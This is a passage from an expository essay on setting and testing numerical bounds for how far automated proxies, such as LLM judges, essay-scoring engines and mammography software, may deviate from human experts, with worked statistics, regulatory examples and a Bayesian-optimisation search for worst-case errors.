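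They also applied the method to published results on language tasks, including 10,000 sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Five annotators had decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The language model SemBERT agreed with the combined labels on 91.9% of the pairs, compared with U, the proven upper limit on human accuracy, of 90.4%. The reported confidence of 99.99% comes from a lower estimate of human accuracy, 87.9%, which leaves out comparisons of each annotator with himself. That estimate is a true upper limit if all annotators are equally accurate. Otherwise it is only an approximation, which improves as the number of annotators grows. Using U in the same formula gives a confidence of about 70%.

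Such a certificate also depends on the test cases. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that popular language benchmarks have serious limitations that distort comparisons between people and models. Even a sound certificate covers only average accuracy, so it can show that a tight bound on average deviation from one expert would be a mistake, but it doesn't limit the worst case.

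### How inconsistency limits the bound

The remaining premise, that someone can limit the departure without giving up too much, may fail because experts vary in their answers to the same case, which is the variation that Goldberg's models removed. The notation a(x) allows the expert only one answer to each case. Suppose instead that an expert accepts or rejects alloy samples and would give her usual answer 90% of the time if she saw the same sample repeatedly. A proxy that always gives her usual answer still disagrees with 10% of her decisions. No proxy can do better, because giving the other answer on any sample would mean disagreeing with 90% of her decisions on it. No proxy can therefore keep disagreement within 5%.

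A proxy that also copied the expert's variation would disagree with her more often. They would both give the usual answer 81% of the time and both give the unusual one 1% of the time, so they would disagree on 18% of decisions. Two of her own decisions on the same sample would also differ 18% of the time, so a 5% bound requires the proxy to match her much more closely than she matches herself.

The same limit applies to numerical decisions. If the metallurgist's zinc figures for one brief vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the expected squared difference between her figure and any fixed answer is at least 0.3², or 0.09. However, her apparent inconsistency in a logbook may be a response to facts the logbook omits, and a proxy with access to those facts could match her more closely. To find out, her employer would have to show her identical cases twice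 without her recognising them.

A bound can avoid the problem by referring to her usual decision. Her employer could ask for three independent decisions on each test sample and take the majority, which would match her usual decision 97.2% of the time. A proxy that always gave her usual decision would then appear to deviate on 2.8% of samples and could meet a 5% bound, but the test would require three times as many expert labels. Repetition reduces only her random variation. If she consistently overrates a certain kind of sample, all three decisions will share the error, and her employer will need other experts or a laboratory test to detect it.

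Whoever sets a bound therefore has to measure the expert's consistency first. Otherwise, under a 5% bound, a large test of single decisions would reject even the best possible proxy, and a small one would pass it fairly often by luck. On a test of 20 samples, a proxy that always gives her usual answer would disagree with her at most once, and therefore pass, about 39% of the time.

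## Ways to measure deviation and state a bound

After choosing a standard and measuring its consistency, one still has to specify what the bound limits. "Within 0.3 of the expert" could refer to the average over a year's cases, to most cases, or to every case. The difference matters most to a person whose case the proxy decides.

### Four forms of bound

Write f(x), as before, for the deviation on case x. A bound on average deviation has the form

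E[f(x)] ≤ b,

where E is the average over cases drawn at random from those the proxy will meet. It tells an employer how much error to expect over many decisions, but it tells someone affected by one decision very little. If the average over 100 cases is 0.2, the deviations add up to 20, and all 20 could fall on her case.

A bound on the share of cases beyond a tolerance τ has the form

P(f(x) > τ) ≤ δ.

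With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, at most one decision in twenty is off by more than 0.5. If nothing sets her case apart from the others, she has at least a 95% chance of a decision within the tolerance. But the bound doesn't limit how far off the other 5% are, and they may all be cases like hers. An average bound implies a weak bound of this kind, because the share of cases beyond τ can't exceed the average divided by τ. An average of 0.2 therefore guarantees only that at most 40% of cases are off by more than 0.5.

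A bound on worst-case deviation, as already defined, has the form

max f(x) ≤ b, over every case x that the proxy may meet.

This protects her whoever she is, provided that her case belongs to the set the bound covers. Gopakumar and colleagues use this form.

They also extend their method to decisions made up of several numbers, such as the percentages of ten elements in an alloy. For these, a bound can limit the worst-case deviation on any single output:

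max |aₖ(x) − Aₖ(x)| ≤ b, over every case x and every output k.

Suppose one proxy is off by 0.1 percentage points on each of the ten elements, and another is off by 0.5 on zinc and 0.5 on aluminium but right about the rest. Both have an average deviation of 0.1, but only the first passes if the largest deviation must stay within b = 0.3. If the outputs have different units, the engineer can divide each deviation by that output's tolerance and require that no ratio exceed 1.

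This example shows how much the choice of form matters. Suppose two proxies decide the same 100 cases. The steady proxy is off by 0.2 on every case, while the erratic proxy is off by 10 on two cases and exactly right on the other 98.

| Measure | Steady proxy | Erratic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average squared deviation | 0.04 | 2 |
| Share of cases off by more than 0.5 | 0% | 2% |
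| Share of cases off by more than 0.1 | 100% | 2% |
| Worst-case deviation | 0.2 | 10 |

Only the steady proxy stays within 0.5 of the expert on every case. Both proxies would pass a rule that allowed 5% of cases to deviate by more than 0.5, but only the erratic one would pass if the tolerance were 0.1. Mean squared error gives large deviations more weight, but it is still an average, so a deviation of 10 on one case in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to it.

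These figures describe all 100 cases. When an engineer has only a sample, each figure is an estimate and needs a confidence limit. Some uses call for a different measure. For example, a designer searching for the best alloy wants to know how much worse the chosen alloy is than the best one available.

### Agreement on categories and scores

When decisions are categories, the average deviation is the rate of disagreement. For example, if an inspector and a proxy each accept or reject 100 alloy samples, it is the fraction of samples on which their decisions differ. The rate of agreement can be high just because one answer is much more common than the others.

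| | Proxy accepts | Proxy rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector accepts | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Inspector rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

They agree on 90 samples. A program that accepted everything without examining it would also agree with her on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement. Pₑ is the rate expected if both raters kept their overall proportions of each answer but answered independently. Here Pₑ is 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868, so κ = (0.90 − 0.868)/(1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. For the program that accepts everything, Pₑ is 0.90 and κ is 0. If the inspector and the proxy had each accepted half the samples and still agreed on 90%, Pₑ would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.80. On a common scale, 0.24 counts as "fair" agreement and 0.80 as "substantial",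 but these labels are conventions that don't account for the consequences of an error.

Kappa also combines both kinds of error in one number. The proxy in the table accepted 8 of the 10 samples that the inspector rejected. If a faulty sample could end up in an aircraft wing, that 80% error rate matters more than the kappa. A bound can limit this rate directly by requiring P(proxy accepts | inspector rejects) ≤ δ.

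For ordered scores, such as marks from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account:

κ_w = 1 − (average weight of the observed gaps)/(average weight expected by chance).

Quadratic weighting squares the gap between two ratings, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also corrects for chance and handles several raters and missing answers.

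Researchers often report a correlation instead, which can be perfect even when the proxy is always wrong. A proxy that marks every essay one point below the expert has a correlation of 1 with her marks. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case on a scale from 0 to 1, where a judge that marks answers 0.3 too low could reach a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

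### Absolute and relative bounds

All the bounds so far are absolute, because b stays the same however much experts differ among themselves. A relative bound compares the proxy's disagreement with people to people's disagreement with each other:

E[L(h, A)] ≤ E[L(h, h′)] + m,

where h and h′ are decisions by two people on the same case, A is the proxy's decision and m is a margin. Testing bodies that allow machines to score essays use both kinds.

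A relative bound doesn't require more agreement than a proxy can achieve. The inspector who gives her usual answer 90% of the time disagrees with herself on 18% of repeated samples. A proxy that always gives her usual answer disagrees with her 10% of the time, so it fails an absolute bound of 5% but meets a relative bound of 18%. However, the relative bound would also pass a proxy that always gives the unusual answer on one sample in ten. It would disagree with her on 90% of those samples and 10% of the rest, or 18% overall. Her lapses are random, but the proxy would misjudge the same samples every time, and those samples might all be of one type.

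A relative bound also becomes looser as the experts become less consistent. If an alloy cracks when its zinc content is 0.3 percentage points off, 0.3 is the limit that matters, even if the firm's metallurgists routinely differ by 0.8. I think an absolute bound is better where the consequences of an error are known, and a relative bound is better where the alternative to the proxy is another person doing the same job.

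Han and colleagues set both an absolute and a relative requirement. Three trained annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and marked each as wrong, partly right or right, and 54 language models marked the same answers. Thirty-six models met the absolute requirement, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average mark. For the relative requirement, Han and colleagues grouped each model with the three annotators, calculated kappa for every pair, and measured how many standard deviations the model's average kappa was from the human average. Twenty-three models were within one standard deviation, and four were more than one above. These 27 passed, with kappas from 0.753 to 0.813. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801.

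The cut-off is less certain than these decimals suggest. Three annotators form only three pairs, which are very few for estimating a standard deviation. According to Han and colleagues, the human average also changes with the model in the group. As a result, Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754.

The four models above the human range agreed with the annotators more than the annotators usually agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether these models are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that cause people to disagree, and agreement alone can't show which is true. Goldberg's formulas show that a proxy can gain accuracy by removing random variation, but he could detect that gain only because his data included the diagnoses.

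### The Alternative Annotator Test

Researchers now routinely ask language models to label data or grade text in place of people. To decide when they may do so, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn a relative bound into a yes-or-no test. It requires at least three human annotators and usually between 50 and 100 cases, and it works as follows:

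1. Leave out one annotator. On each case, find the fraction of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the fraction who gave the same label as the person left out. For numerical answers, use the root mean squared difference instead.
2. Give the model a point if it matches the others at least as well as the person does, and give the person a point if the reverse is true. In a tie, both get a point. Let p_M and p_H be the shares of cases on which the model and the person get a point.
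3. Use a t-test to check whether p_M is significantly greater than p_H − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. If the test succeeds, the model "wins" against that person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and tighten the significance threshold to allow for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of annotators against whom the model wins. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

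Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. The test is therefore most lenient when the model replaces the most skilled people.

The model can also "win" against an expert who does slightly better than it does. Suppose that on 100 cases the model matches the other annotators better than the expert does on 10, worse on 18 and equally well on 72. Then p_M is 0.82 and p_H is 0.90. With ε = 0.2, the model wins if the test shows that it trails by less than 0.2, and an observed gap of 0.08 is small enough (the p-value is about 0.012). If the results against two other experts are the same, all three wins survive the correction and ω is 1, although each expert did better than the model nearly twice as often as the model did better than the expert. With ε = 0.1, the model wins against none of them.

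The choice of ε can decide whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models on ten datasets and found that the models passed almost everywhere with ε above 0.3 and failed almost everywhere with ε below 0.05. They ask researchers to justify their choice of ε and to report how well the human annotators agree.

The main experiments tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the same ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. No model passed on ratings of machine-written summaries when the prompt gave only instructions, but two did when it also included four labelled examples. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on features of colour, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Gemini 1.5 Pro still won against all six annotators on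 the lesion data as a whole, so passing on a whole task doesn't guarantee passing on each part of it.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) give a typical application in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. They had edited language models to remove their knowledge of a concept, such as Harry Potter, and wanted to use another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the edited models could still answer questions about it. Three graduate students judged 120 of the answers. With ε = 0.1, Gemini won against two of the three students, a winning rate of 0.67, with a p-value of 0.027. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concluded that they could confidently rely on Gemini's judgments. That is reasonable for comparing the average success of several editing methods, unless Gemini's mistakes favour one of them. The result is weaker support for relying on any single judgment.

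Researchers who try many models need more caution. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated grading, at least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the combinations passed overall (2,423 of 5,787). The study tried about 56 combinations for each criterion. The correction in step 4 covers the annotators within one test, not the choice of the best of 56 combinations. Researchers who pick the best combination this way should test it again on new cases.

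The test also needs enough cases from each annotator. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used 288 annotators who rated only ten pairs each, so the individual t-tests were too weak for the winning rate to be informative. The paper reports the average of p_M over the annotators instead.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version that doesn't need the same people to label every case. It draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's label, and compares the Krippendorff's alpha of these mixed panels with that of the all-human panels. By default, the mixed panels' alpha may be lower by up to a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha), so if the all-human panels reach 0.60, the mixed panels may fall to 0.56. The model passes if it stays within this margin in at least 95% of random resamples of the cases.

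Newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict whether a model would pass. On a dataset about loneliness, no model passed, although the annotators reached an alpha of 0.90.

One image dataset, CIFAR-10H, comes with independent reference labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed were accurate. The average annotator was right on 94% of the images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

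### What a pass permits

Passing the test supports using the model in place of one more annotator from the same pool, on the same task and mix of cases, but doesn't show that the annotators are right. Like Xu and colleagues' method for certifying superhuman classifiers, both versions of the test rely on human labels and can miss errors that the model shares with people.

The pool can also hide disagreement between groups. Omar and colleagues used conversations that annotators had rated for safety, with 13 groups of annotators defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. If a firm used one of those three to screen conversations, a Latinx user could infer little from the overall pass about whether the model's decisions matched the judgment of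 people like her.

Rare cases are a more general weakness. In the summary ratings that Calderon and colleagues used, the majority score for factual consistency was 5 in 89% of cases. They acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the person left out on most cases. Such a model would never detect an inaccurate summary, which is the main reason for rating consistency. They suggest weighting each case by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that every score counts equally. This helps only if the rare cases have a rare label, and if there are only two such cases in a hundred, the result would depend heavily on those two.

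The test can accept a proxy that breaks a worst-case bound of 0.5 and reject one that stays within it, as the erratic and steady proxies show. Suppose three annotators give identical numbers on all 100 cases. The erratic proxy ties with each of them on 98 cases and loses on two, so p_M is 0.98, p_H is 1, and the proxy passes even with ε = 0.1. It would still pass if it were off by 10,000 on those two cases, because the test counts only who is closer, not by how much. The steady proxy is off by 0.2 every time, so it loses all 100 comparisons and fails. Anyone who has promised to keep every decision within 0.5 therefore has to look for the largest deviation directly.

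## Bounds set by regulators and testing bodies

Setting a bound requires choosing a number and justifying it. Testing companies have done this for essay scoring, and researchers who run mammography trials do it before each trial. European and American lawmakers have mostly required accuracy or human oversight without specifying how much accuracy is enough.

### Limits for machine-scored essays

Williamson, Xi and Breyer, researchers at the American testing company ETS, proposed a widely used set of limits in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate them:

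- The quadratic weighted kappa (or the correlation) between machine and human scores is at least 0.70.
- That kappa is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- The machine's mean score differs from the human mean by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The 0.70 bound is absolute, and the 0.10 bound is relative. The limit on means is meant to detect a machine that marks everyone slightly too high or too low.

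The bound is 0.70 because its square is about a half, so the machine's scores account for roughly half of the variance in the human ones. Half is a convention, unrelated to how much a wrong score harms a pupil. Williamson and his co-authors also wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, a smaller role than scoring most answers alone.

Casabianca and colleagues looked for firmer grounds. They compare the machine's score M with T, the average score that a response would get from many raters:

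PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²]/Var(T).

PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean-squared error) measures how well the machine score M predicts the true score T, without counting the raters' inconsistency as machine error. Nobody observes T, but double ratings show how much raters vary on the same response. Subtracting that variance from the mean squared gap between M and a single rating gives the mean squared gap between M and T. For example, if the mean squared gap to a single rating is 0.40, the raters' variance is 0.25 and Var(T) is 0.75, then the mean squared gap to T is 0.15 and the PRMSE is 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.80.

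The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Casabianca and colleagues found one test question with a kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, both well within the limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. PRMSE has no accepted threshold, so they tried to derive one from the effect of scoring errors on test results. Using the answers of 11,532 pupils to an English-language test, they made the machine's scores on one question worse in steps and recalculated the pupils' results on the whole test. A limit set this way depends on the length of the test and what its results are used to decide.

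### What the limits allow in Texas

Texas uses limits of this kind for STAAR, its state school test. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that Cambium Assessment's automated engine scored 9.69 million written answers in reading and language arts. Human readers also scored 28.2% of these answers, and in those cases the human score was final. For essays, the share was 29.2%, ranging from 23.6% in grade 10 to 37.5% in grade 5.

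About a tenth of the answers went to human readers at random. Others went because they looked unusual or because the engine's estimate of its reliability was in the lowest tenth. The Texas Education Agency says the state's policy is to send at least 25% of answers to human readers, and Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) shows that this was still the practice in September 2026.

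The 25% limits how much work the machine may do alone, and cost strongly influences that limit. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. Officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

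Cambium applied the limits to its own engine. It took most of them from the 2012 framework and one, on exact agreement, from PARCC, a consortium of states that developed school tests. The table gives the worst result for any question in the random sample.

| Measure | Limit | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: exact agreement, compared with two readers | 5.25 points lower | 4.6 points lower |
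| Short answers: kappa, compared with two readers | 0.10 lower | 0.04 lower |
| Short answers: difference in means | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Essays: kappa | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Essays: difference in means | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Every question passed, and on 15 of the 16 short-answer questions, the engine matched the final human score more often than two readers matched each other.

A pupil could still get a very different mark from the one a reader would have given. On sixth-graders' essays, scored from 0 to 6 for their ideas, the engine gave the same score as the readers on 52.4% of the random sample, was one point away on 34.7%, and was two or more points away on 12.9%. Its kappa was nevertheless 0.88, because these essays vary so much in quality that the average squared gap expected by chance is about 9.6. A kappa of 0.88 corresponds to an average squared gap of about 1.15, and the permitted minimum of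 0.70 corresponds to about 2.9, equivalent to being 1.7 points out on every essay.

Some of the large gaps did not affect pupils' final scores, because the engine's confidence was low and a reader's score replaced its own. Among sixth-grade essays sent to readers for low confidence, 29.3% of the engine's scores for ideas differed from the reader's by two or more points. If such essays made up the same proportion of the random sample as of the rest (about 22%), the rate of these gaps among essays that only the engine scored was about 8%, or some 20,000 pupils in one grade. Inconsistency among readers must account for part of this. Two readers scoring the same sixth-grade essay for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 3, agreed only 63.4% of the time.

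The comparison also leaves out about one in ten essays across the state. The engine gives these essays zero under a fixed rule, for example because they have fewer than nine words or copy most of their text from the question, and no reader checks the score.

Cambium repeated the comparison for seven groups of pupils, including Black, Latino and White pupils and those still learning English. All the essay questions passed in every group, but one short-answer question failed among boys and one among English learners. No such test covers individual districts, whose grades can change with a small shift in the mean. In 2026, for example, experts reviewed brief typed answers, such as a single word or number, and gave more credit to about 27,200 pupils. Texas Public Radio reports that this raised the Southwest school district's rating from 79 to 80, enough for a B. The engine had scored none of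 those answers, so the change is not evidence against it.

The Dallas school district checked the scoring by asking for thousands of tests to be rescored, and about a third of the scores went up. If the district picked tests whose scores looked too low, that share is much higher than the error rate across all its pupils' tests.

### Non-inferiority margins in mammography

Essay-scoring software is judged against human readers, whereas a medical trial can follow patients to see who falls ill. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but several countries struggle to find enough radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Screening organisers who let software take over some of this reading mainly need to know that patients will not be much worse off.

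Researchers use a non-inferiority trial to test whether a new method is unacceptably worse than the one it replaces. Before the trial starts, they set a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. The new method passes only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lies on the acceptable side of that margin. A finding of no significant difference is not enough, because the trial may have been too small to detect one.

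The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with software that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. In the software group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The non-inferiority margin for this rate was 20%.

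*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the software passed. The trial does not establish a reduction, because the interval includes 1, although AusDoc claimed a 12% cut in its headline. Screening with the software found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (a specificity of 98.5%).

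The software passed narrowly. Interval cancers are rare, roughly 80 to 90 in each group, so the confidence interval reached about a third above the estimate. For the upper end to stay under 1.20, the observed ratio had to be below about 0.89, which means the software had to look about 11% better than double reading to count as not much worse. It would have failed with a margin of 10%. A trial using that margin would need nearly four times as many women to give an equally good method the same chance of passing. The size of a bound therefore depends partly on how much evidence it is feasible to collect.

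In terms patients can understand, a 20% margin allows about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, at the control group's rate. But the margin applies to radiologists and software working together, so it doesn't limit how far the software may depart from a radiologist or what it would do without one.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares software alone with human readers on 115,973 past cases. With a margin of 5%, the study found the software superior in sensitivity and non-inferior in specificity. The software detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests instead of 5.5%. For every 1,000 women, it would therefore find about two more cancers and recall ten more women. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one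 weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm, which is not apparent when the result is reported as "non-inferior".

### Laws that require accuracy without a number

The EU AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which would include an essay-scoring engine like the one in Texas. Article 15 requires such systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life. The provider has to declare the level and the measure in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum, though it encourages the development of benchmarks that might one day supply one. A provider could declare a kappa of 0.65 or 0.85, and an authority that objected to the lower figure would have to argue that it was not appropriate.

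Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The rule closest to a numerical requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

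The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires disclosure but sets no maximum error rate. Under Article 15, online services that use automation to moderate content must publish indicators of the automation's accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year, though small firms are mostly exempt. The Act doesn't specify who decides what counts as an error. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, users appeal 5% of the removals, and moderators reverse 40% of those. If the platform counts only reversals, its error rate is 2%. A panel that examined a random sample of removals might find 10%, because many people never appeal. Neither figure would include harmful posts that the software left up.

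American rules on home valuation are similar. Mortgage lenders now use software in place of an appraiser to estimate what a house would sell for. Six federal agencies adopted *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), which took effect on 1 October 2025. The rule covers any computerised model that lenders and issuers of mortgage securities use to value a borrower's main home, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). These institutions must have controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation and avoid conflicts of interest. They must also test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. The National Association of Realtors' summary gives no figure for a "high" level of confidence, and each institution writes its own policies.

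American valuation rules do set a number for when an appraisal is required, exempting residential transactions below $400,000. In August 2026, after a presidential order to modernise the rules, three banking and housing finance associations asked regulators to raise this threshold to $625,000 and to let lenders rely on automated tools more freely, as the ABA Banking Journal reported in *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). The threshold limits how much money can depend on a valuation without an appraiser. Like the 25% in Texas and the two people in Article 14, it determines when an expert must take part, but not how far the machine may differ from an expert when none takes part.

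### Why an overseer is not a bound

Lawmakers may hope that a person who can overrule the machine will keep its errors small. Whether this happens depends on how often that person notices an error. Let q be the share of cases on which the proxy is outside the tolerance, m the share of those errors that the overseer fails to correct, and v the share of acceptable outputs that the overseer changes for the worse. The share of final decisions outside the tolerance is then

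q·m + (1 − q)·v.

A duty to appoint an overseer fixes neither m nor v, and m can be large. People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they could have found the right one themselves, which is known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this by having 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

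Suppose a proxy is outside the tolerance on 4% of cases. Overseers who miss the same share of errors as the most experienced of these radiologists would reduce this only to 2.2%. Overseers who match the least experienced would reduce it to 3.2%, and if they also spoiled 1% of the acceptable outputs, the total would be 4.2%, slightly worse than with no overseer. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for real clinics, since it was small and the suggestions were wrong more often than a useful product's would be. On the other hand, overseers who almost never see an error may stop looking for them.

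Automation bias did not ruin the results of the MASAI trial in Sweden, where radiologists had the software's help. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% both with and without the software.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is hard to check, and a better safeguard is to get the human's answer before revealing the machine's. Readers in Texas never see the engine's score. In the mammography study ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. A high score from the software sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Where an overseer has to see the output first, an employer can still estimate m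 by planting cases with known errors and counting how many the overseer misses.

### Who should set the number

The argument for setting a numerical limit in law is that otherwise the provider chooses it. Cambium applied the Texas limits to its own product, and ETS, where the 2012 limits originated, owns an essay-scoring engine. Under the AI Act, the provider selects both the measure and the level. A legal minimum would let a school compare two engines and give a pupil's parents a definite standard to cite in a complaint. It would also stop vendors from competing by quietly accepting larger errors.

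The same minimum is not equally strict in every setting. A kappa of 0.70 allows large gaps between machine and human scores where essays vary widely in quality, but only small ones where the essays are much alike. It would not suit mammography, where the outcome that matters is a missed cancer. Legislators are also slow to revise figures. The lowest essay kappa in Texas was 0.81, so a statutory minimum of 0.70 would have had no effect there. Sector bodies know the measures and can revise them more easily, though in this case they had not raised the figure either.

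The strongest objections to each side concern different parts of the bound, so it makes sense to divide the work between the law and sector bodies. A law could require the provider to fix the number before testing, name the gold standard, and have someone independent test the system on random cases. A sector body could choose the measure and the number, and publish its reasons. Existing laws contain parts of this, such as the random testing in the American valuation rule and the declared accuracy in the AI Act.

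Protecting a pupil who writes an unusual essay would require a different kind of limit. If the engine gave 0 for ideas to a sixth-grade essay that deserved 6, and the essay was not flagged for a human reader, the error would add 0.001 to the average squared gap in the random sample of 35,671 essays and leave the kappa at 0.88.

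## Searching for the largest deviation

An error like the essay scored 0 instead of 6 barely changes an average, so a tester has to search for such cases, and drawing inputs at random is too slow. Hitting a region that covers a fraction r of the range of each of d inputs takes 1/rᵈ draws on average, or a million for r = 1% and three inputs. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires about three million. The aluminium alloys that Gopakumar and colleagues studied have seven inputs, one for each added element, which raises the average to 10¹⁴ draws. Even a region ten times as wide in each direction would take ten million.

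A metallurgist cannot answer a million questions, so the 2018 method uses the results so far to choose each new case. It does this with Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to find the maximum of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or effort. In the experience of Gopakumar and colleagues, the search commonly reaches the maximum within tens of cases per input.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a case

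The method needs an estimate of the deviation on cases that nobody has tested. It gets one from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns each untested case x a normal distribution of plausible deviations, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The estimates depend on a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the deviations on two cases are related. The 2018 experiments used the squared exponential kernel, which for a single input is

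k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Here s is the typical size of the deviation, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly it can change. Two cases much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same deviation, while a test several length scales away is almost no help. After some tests, the mean and variance at x are

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹k.

The vector y lists the measured deviations, the matrix K holds the kernel values for every pair of tested cases, and the vector k holds the kernel values between x and each tested case. I is the identity matrix, and ν² is the variance of the measurement noise, which includes the expert's inconsistency. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured deviations. The variance is k(x, x) before any tests and falls as tests come closer to x. Since y doesn't appear in the second formula, σ depends on which cases were tested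 but not on the deviations measured there.

Each round of the search then has four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the deviations measured so far.
2. Find the case with the highest value of an acquisition function, which is large where the deviation is probably high or very uncertain. A common choice is the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + √β·σ(x), where β determines how much weight uncertainty gets.
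3. Get the expert's decision and the proxy's decision on that case, and measure the deviation.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat until the results settle or the budget runs out.

Suppose a brief gives only a target strength between 400 and 600 megapascals (MPa), and the bound on the absolute difference in zinc is 0.3 percentage points. The metallurgist and the proxy have both answered three briefs, differing by 0.10 points at 400 MPa, 0.20 at 450 and 0.10 at 600. With s = 0.2, ℓ = 50 MPa, no noise and √β = 2, three untested targets compare as follows.

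| Target (MPa) | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425 | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.234 |
| 500 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.433 |
| 550 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.400 |

The expected deviation is highest at 425, but the uncertainty there is small because points on either side have been tested. The uncertainty is greatest at 550. The score, which combines expected deviation and uncertainty, is highest at 500, so the tester asks about 500 next, and the answers differ by 0.24. This result raises the mean at 550 to 0.167 and lowers the standard deviation there to 0.104. The score at 550 falls to 0.376, which is still well above 0.24, so the tester asks about 550 as well. The answers differ by 0.20. After five questions to the metallurgist, the largest known deviation is 0.24.

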